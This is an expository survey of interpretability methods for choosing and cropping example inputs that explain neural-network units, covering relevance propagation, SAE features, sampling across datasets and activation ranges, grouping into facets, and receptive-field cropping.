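Relying on a watermark to recognise a safe is an example of Clever Hans behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, the classifier became less confident but could still recognise the safe from other evidence.

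They then found the classes for which one of the channels, number 361, was most relevant. Besides safes, these included whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. Photographs in all these classes had similar watermarks, often so faint that a person would overlook them. The classifier had apparently learned to treat faint white lettering as weak evidence for any of several household objects.

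Channel 361 was also relevant for pumas and spider webs, where the heatmaps showed it responding to the whiskers and the web. These are legitimate uses, so deleting the channel to fix the watermark problem could make the classifier worse at recognising pumas. Achtibat and colleagues suggest a correction that applies only to the affected classes.

This would have been hard to see in a single list of top images from all classes. The analysis depended on a separate set of reference samples for each class. To make each set, the researcher starts LRP from the score for one class, such as "puma", computes channel 361's relevance to that score for every image, and keeps the images with the highest relevance. Averaging the relevance over each class's images shows which classes are worth a separate set.

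Activation alone can't do this, because a channel's activation doesn't depend on which class the researcher is asking about. She could rank only the images labelled "puma", but that requires labels, and a channel that responds strongly to a puma photograph may be responding to a watermark in the corner or lowering the puma score. She can instead compute relevance for any of the classifier's outputs, including one it did not choose for that image.

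Separate sets can also make a concept easier to name. The mixed list for another VGG-16 channel contained many kinds of objects, but the sets for its three most relevant classes showed strawberries, ambulance stripes, and hens' combs and wattles, all of them red. The sets for a channel for dotted textures showed thimbles, chain mail and limpkins, which are speckled birds. A classifier of clothing pictures used a channel for thin lines to detect trouser legs in one class and bag handles in another.

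### What relevance depends on

Two people who run the same image through the same network will get the same activations, but their relevances may differ if they use different rules to divide the score.

For most convolutional layers, Achtibat and colleagues did not use the basic rule given above, because it can produce noisy results in deep networks. They used the $z^+$ rule, which ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones:

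$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(0,\, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\, z_{kj})}\, R_j$$

For the woodpecker with features (3, 1), this rule gives red spots all 2 points and metal none, instead of 3 and −1. It can also change the order of the images. A third photograph, of a red toolbox with metal clasps, has features (4, 3).

| Photograph | Activation of red spots | Relevance, basic rule | Relevance, $z^+$ rule |
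|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lights (5, 6) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Toolbox (4, 3) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Woodpecker (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The basic rule ranks the toolbox first, while the $z^+$ rule ranks the woodpecker first. In this tiny network, the basic rule gives the same ranking as activation once the images with zero output are removed, and the $z^+$ rule ranks the images by output. Both are reasonable measures of how much the network used the red-spot feature, and we can't tell from the network which is correct.

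Two versions of a network that compute identical outputs for every input may still divide the relevance score differently if their layers are arranged differently. Achtibat and colleagues therefore convert networks to a standard form before computing relevance. This makes results comparable, but the scores still depend on an arbitrary choice of form.

Relevance maximization also favours images that the network classifies confidently, because LRP starts from the class score and a higher score gives it more relevance to share out. Suppose one photograph has a score of 20 for "woodpecker" and the red-spot channel gets 10% of it, for a relevance of 2. In a second photograph with a score of 5, the channel gets 30%, for a relevance of 1.5. The first photograph ranks higher even though the channel mattered less to the network's answer.

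That can be an advantage, because it keeps out images the network can't make sense of. It becomes a problem when the researcher adds photographs from another dataset. A bird classifier gives low scores to photographs of other objects, so few of them reach the top. To correct for this, one can divide each channel's relevance by the total for its layer, ignoring signs:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R}{\sum_k |R_k|}$$

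When Achtibat and colleagues did this for a bird classifier, more of the added ImageNet photographs appeared among the reference samples. These often illustrated a colour or texture more clearly, because they had less in common with each other than photographs of birds do. But after the correction, low confidence no longer keeps a photograph from ranking highly, so the reference samples can include photographs in which the classifier recognises nothing.

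A more basic objection is that relevance covers only the uses the researcher asks about. If a channel responds to green but the classifier makes little use of green for its existing classes, the relevance list will leave green out. Someone who plans to retrain the classifier for a new task, or who worries about how it will behave on unusual images, would want to know about green. An image may fool the network by exciting a channel in a way that was never useful during training.

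This objection counts against replacing activation with relevance, but not against using both. Achtibat and colleagues describe activation as a measure of stimulation and relevance as a measure of utility, and they recommend looking at the two sets of examples side by side. For channel 361, "white strokes" better describes what excites the channel, and "mostly lettering, sometimes whiskers and webs" better describes what the classifier uses it for. A caption such as "what this neuron detects" can mislead readers without identifying which ranking produced the images.

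### Pictures with several objects

Choosing an output matters more when a network produces many outputs for one picture. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a class. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) adapted CRP to both kinds of network in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*.

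Only LRP's starting point changes with the type of network. For a detector, LRP starts from the class score of one box. For a segmentation network, it starts with a relevance of 1 at every pixel that the network assigned to the class, and 0 elsewhere. In a photograph of a horse and rider, the most active channels may be responding to the rider, which doesn't help explain why the network found a horse. A channel for spotted skin activates on every giraffe in a picture, but its relevance to one box is concentrated on the giraffe in that box.

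Dreyer and colleagues repeated the switching-off test with several ways of ranking channels in two segmentation networks (UNet and DeepLabV3+) and two detectors (YOLOv5 and YOLOv6). A higher number means the output fell faster as they switched off the top-ranked channels. The ε rule is the basic rule with a small number added to the denominator, and the γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions.

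| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε rule | 4.32 | 3.24 | 2.39 | 1.45 |
| LRP, γ rule | 4.90 | 2.78 | 2.02 | 1.34 |
| LRP, $z^+$ rule | 4.57 | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.20 |
| Gradient | 4.81 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 | 2.10 | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Mean activation | 2.91 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

Every version of LRP beat both versions of activation in all four networks. The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a channel's activation changed slightly, also beat both versions of activation in all four, and in DeepLabV3+ it beat LRP too. No LRP rule was best everywhere. The results support ranking by some measure of effect on the output more clearly than they support LRP in particular.

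The method also revealed uses that activation would not have. In YOLOv6, channels that respond to dogs were relevant for detecting frisbees. When Dreyer and colleagues painted the dog out of one photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. The images that activate such a channel most would presumably show dogs, without indicating that the network also uses the channel to detect frisbees.

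There was a similar but lopsided link between surfboards and people. In the training data, 97% of pictures with a surfboard also contained a person, but only 5% of pictures with a person contained a surfboard. Switching off person channels affected surfboard detection more than switching off surfboard channels affected person detection.

### Transformers and SAE features

LRP needs new rules for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An ordinary layer multiplies activations by fixed weights, but a transformer's attention layers, which move information between tokens, multiply activations by other activations. The basic rule doesn't specify how to split the credit between the activations being multiplied.

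*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules inside the attention blocks but did not pass relevance through the MLP blocks, the other main component of a transformer. This is a serious gap for anyone studying neurons, because the neurons researchers try to explain are usually in the MLP blocks.

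Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for attention and tested them on language models and vision transformers. The method assigns relevance to internal units as well as inputs, using about as much computation as one backward pass. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses this kind of method to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks. It notes that a single pass gives the relevance of every internal state but doesn't show how relevance flows from one state to another. Tracing that flow takes a separate calculation for each state, so the paper runs these calculations in batches and drops the states with little relevance.

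The choice of attribution method still matters. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores several methods on how well they identify the attention heads and MLP blocks that a language model needs for a task. On an addition task, AttnLRP scored 1.19 and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two inputs, scored 1.20. Multiplying each activation by its gradient, a much simpler method, scored 0.14. On a task that involves identifying who received an object in a sentence, the scores were 1.30, 1.46 and 0.65, in the same order. A researcher who ranked examples by relevance could therefore get quite different lists from two methods that are both meant to measure use.

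LRP can score SAE features in the same way, by dividing relevance among the terms of the SAE's sum. That sum only approximates the layer's activations, so some of the relevance belongs to the part the SAE failed to capture.

Choosing an output is harder for text than for photographs. An ImageNet classifier gives one answer per image, but a language model scores every possible next token at every position in a passage. To rank passages by a feature's relevance, the researcher has to choose which of these scores to divide, such as the score of the token that came next. The equivalent of a class-specific set would be a set for one predicted token, such as the passages in which a feature contributed most to predicting "Title".

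Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe a system for searching and labelling the units of a network in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. The system collects the images that activate each neuron most, and uses CRP only to crop them and to measure how much each neuron contributed to a given prediction. They say the approach would also work for SAE features, but their experiments use neurons. They had no version of CRP available for vision transformers, so they used enlarged activation maps instead, although AttnLRP had already extended LRP to such networks.

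LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, takes a similar approach. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* describes using relevance to find which neurons matter for a language model's prediction, and activation maximization to label those neurons or SAE features. In both tools, relevance helps to decide which units to examine, but the examples that explain them still come from a ranking by activation.

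## Choosing a set that covers everything the unit responds to

A list of top inputs shows only the inputs from one dataset that activate a unit most strongly, and it may illustrate only one of several things the unit responds to. Researchers can add inputs that activate the unit less strongly, inputs from other datasets, and inputs that illustrate the other things it responds to, although the wider set may be harder to read.

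### One neuron, several datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested how much the dataset matters in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an early language model from Google whose last layer can summarise a sentence as 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron and found the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four collections. The collections were questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels, with 624,712 sentences in total.

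On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from the question-answering passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who saw only one of these lists could have named the neuron with confidence.

Two annotators checked how common this was by looking for a pattern in each list of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists of top sentences, but in only 4 of the 29 lists of random sentences. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. That average may come from few neurons, because the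 paper's counts for the four collections add up to 25 lists.

The annotators also looked at the top sentences for random directions, which are randomly weighted mixtures of all 768 neurons. They found patterns in 27 of these 33 lists, about the same proportion as for neurons. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences isn't evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end differ from one collection to the next. Similarly, the northernmost towns in France have Flemish names and people in the northernmost towns in Italy speak German, but neither fact explains what "north" means.

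A few unusual sentences also fill many of the top-ten places. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences least like the others filled 48% of these places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing these sentences did not eliminate the illusion. A third cause is that some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One found 1.6 patterns per list, while another found 0.56.

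Some of BERT's neurons do seem to have a consistent meaning. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often common words occurred in each group. In a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four datasets, but chance would produce far fewer, since a random order is steady only 1.7% of the time in even one dataset. The researchers could see this consistency because they used the whole range of activations and several datasets.

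It is less clear how far the result applies to SAE features, which are zero on most tokens. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model explain features using examples from each of two large text collections. The explanations scored about equally well, with medians of 0.74 and 0.76 on a test where 0.5 is chance. This is reassuring about the quality of the explanations, but the two collections may still have led to different explanations of the same feature.

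The dataset affected which features could be explained. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% never activated on 10 million tokens of one collection, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. With a collection closer to the SAE's training data, those figures fell to 1% and 15%. A smaller SAE with 16,000 features had fewer that rarely activated, so the problem may grow as SAEs get larger and their features more specialised.

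*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) explained and scored about 250 features separately with text from the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub. Average scores were similar across the collections, but individual features' scores differed. Even between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text, the ten features with the best explanations by one measure overlapped less than chance would predict. Differences between the collections may not be the cause, because new random draws from a single collection also changed the scores considerably.

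It is sensible to take examples from several collections and to say where each came from. If a feature's examples show songs in one collection and dates in another, a reader can see that neither "songs" nor "dates" fully describes the feature. But a difference between collections isn't always a fault in the explanation, because a feature that activates only on computer code may be a feature for code.

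### Sampling weaker activations

To cover more of the activation range, a researcher can discard the inputs with zero activation, sort the rest by activation, split them into groups of equal size and draw a few examples from each. These groups are called quantiles, or quartiles if there are four and deciles if there are ten.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quartile. Each example consisted of the token on which the feature was active and up to 32 tokens before it. Suppose a feature is active on 400 tokens, with activations up to 12. Its set might look like this:

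| Group | Tokens | Activations | Examples shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | 100 | 3 to 12 | 10 strongest, plus 5 |
| Second quarter | 100 | 1 to 3 | 5 |
| Third quarter | 100 | 0.4 to 1 | 5 |
| Weakest quarter | 100 | 0 to 0.4 | 5 |

Half of the 30 examples come from the strongest quarter, so the main concept should still be easy to see. The quarters contain equal numbers of tokens but cover very different ranges, because most of this feature's activations are weak. Dividing the activation range of 0 to 12 into four equal parts would put 300 of the 400 tokens, all those with activations below 3, into one group.

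Using explanations based on these sets, a second model could tell active passages from inactive ones with an average AUC of 0.72 to 0.83 for randomly chosen features in ordinary SAEs from eight language models. Delisle and Tan did not compare this scheme with others, and they took all their examples from one collection of Wikipedia articles. The scheme covers the range of activations, but the examples still depend on the dataset.

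Paulo and colleagues compared ways of sampling examples, using more than 500 SAE features. For each feature, they showed the language model Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. The passages were either the strongest examples, a random sample of all active examples, or equal numbers from each quantile. They then tested each resulting explanation on 100 active passages, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones.

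They scored the explanations in three ways. For detection, another language model read the explanation and judged which passages would activate the feature. For fuzzing, it judged whether the marked words in a passage were the right ones. The embedding score measured whether a smaller model found the explanation more similar to active passages than to inactive ones. The medians were:

| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
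|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| From each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Explanation of a random feature | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Wider sampling was better on the first two scores and worse on the third. These differences are small compared with the variation between features. For quantile sampling, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.64 to 0.85. The test also somewhat favours wider sampling, because it weights the weakest decile as heavily as the strongest. Someone who cares mostly about strong activations might reasonably weight them more.

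Random and quantile sampling gave nearly the same results, as expected, because quantiles contain equal numbers of examples and a random sample of 40 therefore takes about four from each decile. Drawing from each quantile matters more for small sets, since a random sample of eight has a 10% chance of including nothing from the strongest quarter.

The number of examples had a similarly modest effect. Increasing it from 10 to 40 raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and increasing it to 60 brought no further improvement.

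### Whether weak activations help

Two features from the same study show what a reader can gain or lose by including weak activations. The model's explanation based on the strongest examples of the first feature was that it responds to buffers, things that separate or protect other things. A sample from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The explanation based on that sample had a detection score of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the one based on the strongest examples. The feature may simply respond to the letters "buff", which a reader would not have guessed from the strongest examples.

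For the second feature, the model used the strongest examples to write a clear explanation about food, often leftovers, which had a detection score of 0.89. In the wider sample, weak examples hid this pattern, and the model wrote a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, barely above chance.

Across all features, explanations based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting inactive passages but missed more of the weak activations. Every kind of explanation became less accurate at lower activations, so the difficulty doesn't come only from the choice of examples. Some weak activations may have no simple description. The weakest activations of Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature, for instance, were mostly on other text, so five examples drawn from them might include one Arabic word and four unrelated ones.

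One way to limit this noise is to set a minimum activation. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method that uses SAE features to find where two language models perform differently, starts with the 50 words that activate a feature most. It drops a word only if it is among the weakest quarter and its activation is at most 25% of the highest. If the highest is 8, a word in the weakest quarter stays if its activation is above 2. This removes the weakest examples when a feature has a few very strong activations, and removes nothing when all the activations are similar. But any such cutoff also removes weak examples of a real second concept.

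It seems better to keep some weak examples but show them separately, with their activations. A reader who sees Arabic in the stronger groups and a mixture in the weakest can then keep "Arabic" as the explanation and note that the feature also responds weakly to other text. For the buffer feature, the same display would show that "Buffy" activates it less than "buffer" does.

Even a wide sample can miss a rare concept. If a second concept accounts for a fraction $p$ of a unit's active examples, a random sample of $n$ active examples misses it completely with probability

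$$(1-p)^n$$

If a concept accounts for 5% of the examples, a random sample of 20 will contain no examples of it 36% of the time, and a sample of 40 will contain none 13% of the time. A sample that includes the concept will probably have only one or two examples of it, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise. Sorting a larger pool of examples into groups makes a rare concept easier to recognise.

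### Grouping similar examples

An image classifier's output unit for "grocery store" has to respond to rows of vegetables, cashiers and shopfronts seen from a car park. These different appearances of the same concept are called facets. A single image synthesised for the unit tended to mix pieces of several facets, so Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the examples in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*.

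The researchers started with the roughly 1,300 training images of a class. For each image, they recorded the 4,096 activations in a layer near the output and compressed these to two numbers, so that similar images lay close together on a plane. The k-means algorithm then divided the points into ten groups. It begins with ten provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers then averaged the 15 images nearest each centre and used the result, instead of random noise, as the starting point for a synthesised image.

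For "bell pepper", this gave separate images of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", it separated the rows of seats inside from the front of the building at night. The groups of photographs are useful as reference samples by themselves, since one or two from each group are likely to cover much more than the top ten.

The method also works for units inside the network, which have no class label. For each unit, Nguyen and colleagues grouped the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed more with each layer, first in angle or colour and later in the number and kind of objects. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that units with distinct facets exist but not how common they are.

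But a group of similar photographs may not be a facet of the unit, because the method groups images by everything the network detects in them, including backgrounds that may not affect the unit. One group for "bell pepper" contained stuffed peppers, but the image synthesised from it showed no proper stuffed pepper, perhaps because the stuffing doesn't affect the unit. The groups for "fishing reel" differed partly in whether the background was white, dark, ocean or forest.

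The researcher also has to choose the number of groups. One unit responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and the images synthesised for it seemed to blend them. More groups might have separated them, but that would be a mistake if the unit really represents "something underwater". Nguyen and colleagues left this open.

### Grouping examples by what excited the unit

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) groups examples by how the network produced the unit's activation, rather than by everything in the picture. If a unit responds to both dogs and mazes, different units in the layer below presumably activate it in each case.

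The method begins with the 100 images that activate the unit most. For each image, it divides the unit's activation among the units in the layer below, using the activation of each lower unit times its gradient:

$$R_i = a_i \,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation of the unit under study and $a_i$ is the activation of lower unit $i$. A lower unit gets a large attribution only if it is active and affects the unit under study. Each image has a list of attributions, one for each lower unit. K-means divides these lists into groups, and the researcher shows a separate set of reference samples for each group. A new image belongs to the group with the nearest centre.

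Suppose a unit adds together the activations of a fur unit and a parallel-lines unit, and receives nothing from a water unit:

| Photograph | Activations (fur, lines, water) | Attributions (fur, lines, water) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (6, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) |
| Dog by a lake | (6, 0, 10) | (6, 0, 0) |
| Hedge maze | (0, 6, 0) | (0, 6, 0) |
| Hedge maze by a lake | (0, 6, 10) | (0, 6, 0) |

The best way to split the images into two groups by activation is to separate photographs with and without a lake, because water makes the largest difference between the images. Splitting them by attribution separates the dogs from the mazes, regardless of water.

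Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to units near the output of three ResNet image classifiers. It divided one unit's examples into hairy dogs and mazes, another's into printed letters and orcas, and a third's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Some units had two more closely related groups, such as white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings.

To test the groups on a larger scale, they cropped the examples to the relevant part and ran the crops through CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images usually get similar lists. If the grouping is good, the lists should be close together within each group and far apart between groups.

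PURE separated the crops better than grouping by the activations in the unit's own layer did, in all three networks and for every number of groups tried, from two to five. It came close to a method that groups the crops themselves using another image model, DINOv2. PURE used only the network's internal attributions for the full images, so this is good evidence that the attributions reflect the part of the image that matters.

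Another test compared which pairs of examples were similar according to PURE and according to CLIP. PURE matched CLIP more closely than activations did. For a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the activations differed depending on whether the picture also contained an aeroplane or a boat, although neither was relevant to the unit's response.

### Where the groups fail

K-means always produces the number of groups the researcher asks for. Two of the units Dreyer and colleagues show seem to have three meanings, so dividing them into two groups left at least one group mixed. One of these was among only five units they chose at random. A unit that responds only to chains also gets two groups, and a reader might look for a difference between them that doesn't exist. CLIP distances suggest that single-concept units are common, since grouping made a large difference for only a few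 hundred of the 2,048 units in one network.

PURE can also group images by object class rather than by the unit's concept. One unit had many lacewings among its top images, and another had many buckeyes. The images in each of these classes had very similar attributions, so PURE put them in a group of their own. Grouping by activations had the same problem with both units.

CLIP may be wrong in some of the disagreements. One unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, including the blades of toy windmills and the ears of dogs. CLIP puts the windmills and dogs in separate groups because they look like different things, but the unit is probably responding to the same shape in both. A method that correctly kept them together would do worse on the CLIP test. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing with people or with units whose concepts are known in advance.

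PURE also can't find a concept that is absent from the top 100 images. A researcher could apply the same grouping to examples from every quantile, though the weaker examples may have less distinct attributions.

### Several descriptions for one text unit

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) combines wider sampling with grouping for language models. The method takes 1,000 excerpts of up to 512 tokens from the top 1% by average activation, far more than the usual top-ten list but still only the strong end of the range. A sentence-embedding model turns each excerpt into a list of numbers, and k-means uses these lists to divide the excerpts into five groups. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then describes each group from its 20 strongest excerpts.

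The descriptions help with choosing the number of groups. For one unit, nearly all of the five descriptions mentioned units of time, which suggests that the unit has one concept and the extra groups are redundant. Another unit, which an earlier method had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, got descriptions about quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an". PRISM measures how similar the five descriptions are and treats low similarity as a sign of several concepts.

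To test a description, Kopf and colleagues generated new text that fitted it and checked whether the unit was more active on this text than on ordinary text. They compared the results with existing methods that give each unit one description. The scores are AUCs:

| Description tested | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE features | Gemma SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
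| Best of PRISM's five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Average of PRISM's five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Existing single description | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Scoring only the best of five descriptions gives PRISM an unfair advantage over a method that produces just one. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL's neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly above the existing method's 0.64. The best of five correct descriptions scored 0.85, well above both, so PRISM does find real concepts in these neurons. But on average, its descriptions are no better than the single description, and in three of the four cases they are worse.

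PRISM gives no clear benefit for SAE features. Many of them may have only one concept to find, which is consistent with the Gemma features getting the most similar descriptions. Ranking by average activation may also contribute, because it can hide a strong activation on a single token. PRISM also groups excerpts by their overall meaning, so it can separate two passages on different topics even if the same word activated the feature in both.

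SAE features can still have several meanings, and those that do may matter more than their number suggests. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and measured each feature's share of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. Averaging interpretability over all features hides this, because it gives a rarely used feature as much weight as one that contributes to almost every input. A researcher with time to group examples for only some features would do well to start with those with the largest shares.

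## Why a full-size example can hide the feature, and how cropping helps

A well-chosen set of photographs can still mislead if the unit responds to only a small part of each one. People tend to look at the largest or most striking object, which may have nothing to do with the activation. One example is the vegetation-on-the-horizon unit that Dreyer and colleagues describe, neuron 1028 in the classifier ResNet-101, whose photographs sometimes also contain an aeroplane or a boat. A reader could easily name the neuron "vehicles", or conclude that it is polysemantic, without noticing the strip of greenery in the distance. (The number identifies a neuron only within one network. Neuron 1028 in ResNet-50 responds to human arms.)

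Cropping each photograph to the part that produced the activation would remove the aeroplanes and boats, but a researcher first has to work out which part that is.

### The receptive field

The network's structure limits which part of an example can matter to a unit. At each position in the activation map, only one region of the input, called the receptive field, can affect the unit's activation there. This region gets wider with depth because each layer computes its values from small windows of the layer below.

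Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a recursion for its width. It starts at the layer under study, where the width is 1, and works down to the pixels:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of layer $l$'s window and $s_l$ is its stride, the distance the window moves between one position and the next. Solving the recursion gives the width in pixels:

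$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

A layer with kernel width $k_l$ widens the receptive field by $k_l - 1$ steps, and the size of each step in pixels is the product of all the earlier strides. For example, a small network might have two 3×3 convolutions, then a 2×2 pooling layer with a stride of 2, then another 3×3 convolution. The pooling layer keeps one value from each 2×2 block, which halves the width of the map.

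| Layer | Window width | Stride | Pixels per step | Pixels added | Field width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

A 10×10 crop is about 0.2% of a 224×224 photograph, so cropping to the field removes almost everything that could distract a reader.

Cropping to the field is much less useful in deep layers. By the same arithmetic, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has a field 196 pixels wide, so a crop from the middle of a photograph keeps 77% of it. In ResNet-101, the field at the final layer is 1,027 pixels wide, several times the width of the photograph. Cropping neuron 1028's examples to its receptive field would leave the whole photograph, including the boats.

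### From a position in the map to a crop

To make a receptive-field crop, a program finds the position where the activation map is highest and traces it back to the pixels. If that position is column $u$ of the map, counting from zero, the field runs from pixel column $u_0$ to pixel column $v_0$:

$$u_0 = S u - P \qquad\qquad v_0 = u_0 + r_0 - 1$$

$S$ is the product of all the strides. $P$ accounts for padding, the border of zeros that many networks add around a map so that it doesn't shrink at every layer. The same formulas give the rows.

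Suppose the small network adds one position of padding at each convolution, so that $S$ is 2 and $P$ is 4. If the red-spot channel's map peaks at column 30 and row 50, the crop covers pixel columns 56 to 65 and rows 96 to 105. If the peak is at column 0, the field runs from −4 to 5, and only six of its ten columns are in the photograph. The program can either show a narrower crop or keep all the crops the same size by filling the missing part with a plain colour.

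Image borders cut off more receptive fields in deep networks. By the same formulas, only 4 of the 196 positions in the last convolutional map of VGG-16 have a field that fits entirely inside the photograph. At a corner position, the visible part of the field is 106 pixels wide. The size of a crop from this layer therefore depends mostly on where the peak was, and isn't a reliable sign of how large the concept is.

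The calculation is more complicated for networks like ResNets, in which a signal can take several routes through the layers. If the routes are aligned, the field is that of the route with the largest one. LRP provides an alternative that doesn't require anyone to list the strides. A program assigns a relevance of 1 to the peak position and divides it equally among all the lower units connected to it, ignoring their weights and activations:

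$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{R_j}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of lower units that feed unit $j$. The program repeats this at every layer, and the pixels that end up with any relevance at all are the receptive field. The crop is the smallest box that contains them.

This flat rule gives more relevance to pixels near the centre of the field, because more routes lead from them to the unit. With three layers of 3-wide windows, seven neighbouring pixels in a row have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the unit. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one.

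Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence on a unit is similarly concentrated in real networks. They measured how much a small change in each pixel would change the unit's output, and found that this influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. In theory, the width of the influential region grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the full field grows in direct proportion to the number of layers. The influential region therefore takes up a smaller share of the field as networks get deeper.

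In a network trained to label street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, but the influential region was about 150 pixels across, up from about 100 before training. A circle 150 pixels across covers about 7% of a 505-pixel square, so a crop of the full field would consist mostly of pixels with little influence.

Cutting every crop to 150 pixels because of this result would be a mistake. The measurement describes the typical influence of each position, but a particular photograph may have its most important evidence near the edge of the field, so a better crop depends on the photograph as well as the network.

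### Cropping with the activation map

The photograph's activation map is the simplest evidence of which part matters. A program can enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and keep the areas where the activation is high. This assumes that the part of the photograph responsible for an activation lies close to where the activation appears, which Luo and colleagues' result makes plausible.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, use this approach in Describe-and-Dissect, a system that writes descriptions of neurons automatically. For each map, the system has to decide what counts as high. It uses Otsu's method, which tries every possible threshold and chooses the one that best separates the map's values into two groups, by maximising

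$$\sigma^2 = W_b\, W_f\, (\mu_b - \mu_f)^2$$

$W_b$ and $W_f$ are the fractions of positions below and above the threshold, and $\mu_b$ and $\mu_f$ are the average activations of the two groups. Suppose twelve of a map's 16 positions have an activation of 1, two have 7 and two have 9. A threshold between 1 and 7 scores 0.75 × 0.25 × 7², or about 9.2. A threshold between 7 and 9 scores about 5.6, so the method chooses the lower one and keeps all four strong positions.

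The system then traces the outline of each area above the threshold, puts a rectangle around it and cuts out the largest rectangles. To avoid near-copies, it skips a rectangle that overlaps too much with an earlier one. It measures overlap as the shared area divided by the total area the two rectangles cover, so two 60×60 squares that share half their area score 1/3. The paper gives the limit as 4, which must be a misprint because the measure can't exceed 1.

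Otsu's method computes a threshold for each map, so a researcher doesn't have to choose a single threshold for both faint and strong responses. But it divides any map whose values differ at all. If a photograph of a brick wall activates a channel almost evenly, the method will still separate some bricks from others, and the crop will suggest a meaningful boundary where there is none.

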